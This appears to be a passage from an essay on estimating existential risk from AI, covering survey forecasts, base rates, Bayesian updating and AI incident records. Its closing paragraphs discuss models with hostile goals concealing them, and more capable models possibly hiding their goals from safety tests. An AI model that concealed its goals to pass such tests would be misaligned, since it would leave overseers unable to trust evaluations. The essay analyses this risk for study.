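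The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, compared with their forecast of 0.225% without that assumption.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

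| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a global one could happen. The panel's other forecasts make that plausible. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If these forecasts are right, a smaller disaster is much more likely than a global one, though it would not necessarily come first.

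Another 2026 survey produced far more alarming headlines, but its definition of catastrophe was much broader than the other panel's threshold of more than 800 million deaths. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), such results included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

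The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panel, in effect, which reference class AI belongs to. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts put the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's at 35%, to agriculture's at 24%, and to that of the rise of humans at 11%. Most of the remaining probability went to smaller impacts.

These answers can serve as rough weights, although they measure impact rather than danger. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.5% if AI resembles any earlier technology and 17%, the great-ape figure, if it resembles the rise of humans. The overall risk is then

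0.89 × 0.5% + 0.11 × 17% = 2.3%

Four-fifths of this comes from the class that experts considered only 11% likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that surveys like these overstate the danger. People who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

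### Predictions that come true early

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found that checking forecasters' earlier forecasts to decide whom to trust can make even perfect forecasters look as if they underestimate how often things happen.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2040. By 2030, ten of them have happened, so ten questions are settled and 90 are still open. Anyone who checks only the settled questions then will find that every event given a 30% chance happened. When the remaining questions close in 2040, about 30 of the 100 events will have happened.

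Lehmann gives the example of the 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published for California in 2008. The agency gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and the area had one of magnitude 7.1 in 2019. This doesn't show that the forecasts were too low, because those for areas that have been quiet so far can't be checked until 2038.

The effect is usually smaller when most deadlines have passed. Lehmann examined 2,018 events on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were known by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points relative to the forecasts. The remedy is to leave out every event whose deadline is still in the future, even if its outcome is already known.

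Some participants in the 2022 tournament made the common argument that AI would advance quickly because recent progress had been faster than predicted. That may well be true, but an AI milestone that arrives early counts as a forecasting error immediately, while a late one doesn't count until its deadline passes. A fair test would use only predictions whose deadlines have passed. Skeptics' lists of technologies are biased in the opposite direction because they leave out failures.

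Even in a fair test, a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone's estimate of extinction risk should be 1% or one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always give the true probability, except that one never goes below 1%. If they answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to tell them apart reliably by the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors. The number is so large partly because one of them may get easier questions. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still roughly 50 times as many as Lehmann had from Metaculus.

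### How much the correction matters

The Jeffreys formula gives a base rate of 0.5% for a hundred inventions without an existential catastrophe, as in Scott Alexander's list of major inventions. The rate rises to 5% if the list is limited to nine technologies that could affect the whole world at once.

Putting airships and leaded petrol back on the list would barely change either figure.

Suppose some evidence about AI is ten times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, this evidence raises a base rate of 0.5% to about 5% (odds of 1 to 199 become 10 to 199) and a base rate of 5% to 34% (odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19). The table shows the effect of stronger and weaker evidence.

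| How much likelier the evidence is if AI is dangerous | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as likely | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Equally likely | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3 times | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10 times | 5% | 34% |
| 30 times | 13% | 61% |

A skeptic therefore needs both a long list and weak evidence of danger to reach a very low estimate. Someone who accepts the long list but thinks the evidence is ten times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't still arrives at 5%, as does someone who uses the short list but finds the evidence uninformative.

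A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. If they put AI on the short list because it can copy itself and act everywhere at once, those traits have already raised the estimate from 0.5% to 5%. The same traits should not also count toward the evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. That evidence should be new, such as how AI systems behave in tests or in use.

### AI's own record

AI systems have already failed in ways that their developers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. In training, it had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. An early version of the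 Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected people to have.

Recorded AI incidents don't give a failure rate, because the AI Incident Database collects them from news reports, which cover only some incidents. The incidents are also weak evidence on whether AI is better compared to turbojets or to new species, because people who favor either comparison expect early AI systems to go wrong.

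The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that an AI model's goals are harmless. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether its goals are harmless or hostile, so its clean record is no evidence about its goals. If a hostile model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a year without one would favor harmless goals by only 1.001 to 1. Even if the chance were one half, it would favor them by only 2 to 1. The risk could therefore rise with each more capable model even if nothing had gone wrong with the previous one.

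Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests a more optimistic reading. A model can reveal bad goals by breaking smaller rules before it is able to destroy humanity. Developers who catch this can correct the problem before they build a more capable model, which is how people made earlier technologies safe. If models usually misbehave in small ways before they misbehave in large ones, the record of current models is useful evidence about future ones.

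The strength of a passed safety test as evidence that a model is harmless depends on how often such tests catch models with hostile goals. If they catch 95% of those models and never flag a harmless one, passing multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by 20. If they catch only 20%, passing multiplies the odds by just 1.25. Developers could estimate the detection rate by secretly training some models to misbehave and counting how many the testers catch. They would have to repeat this as models improved, because more capable models might be better at hiding their goals.
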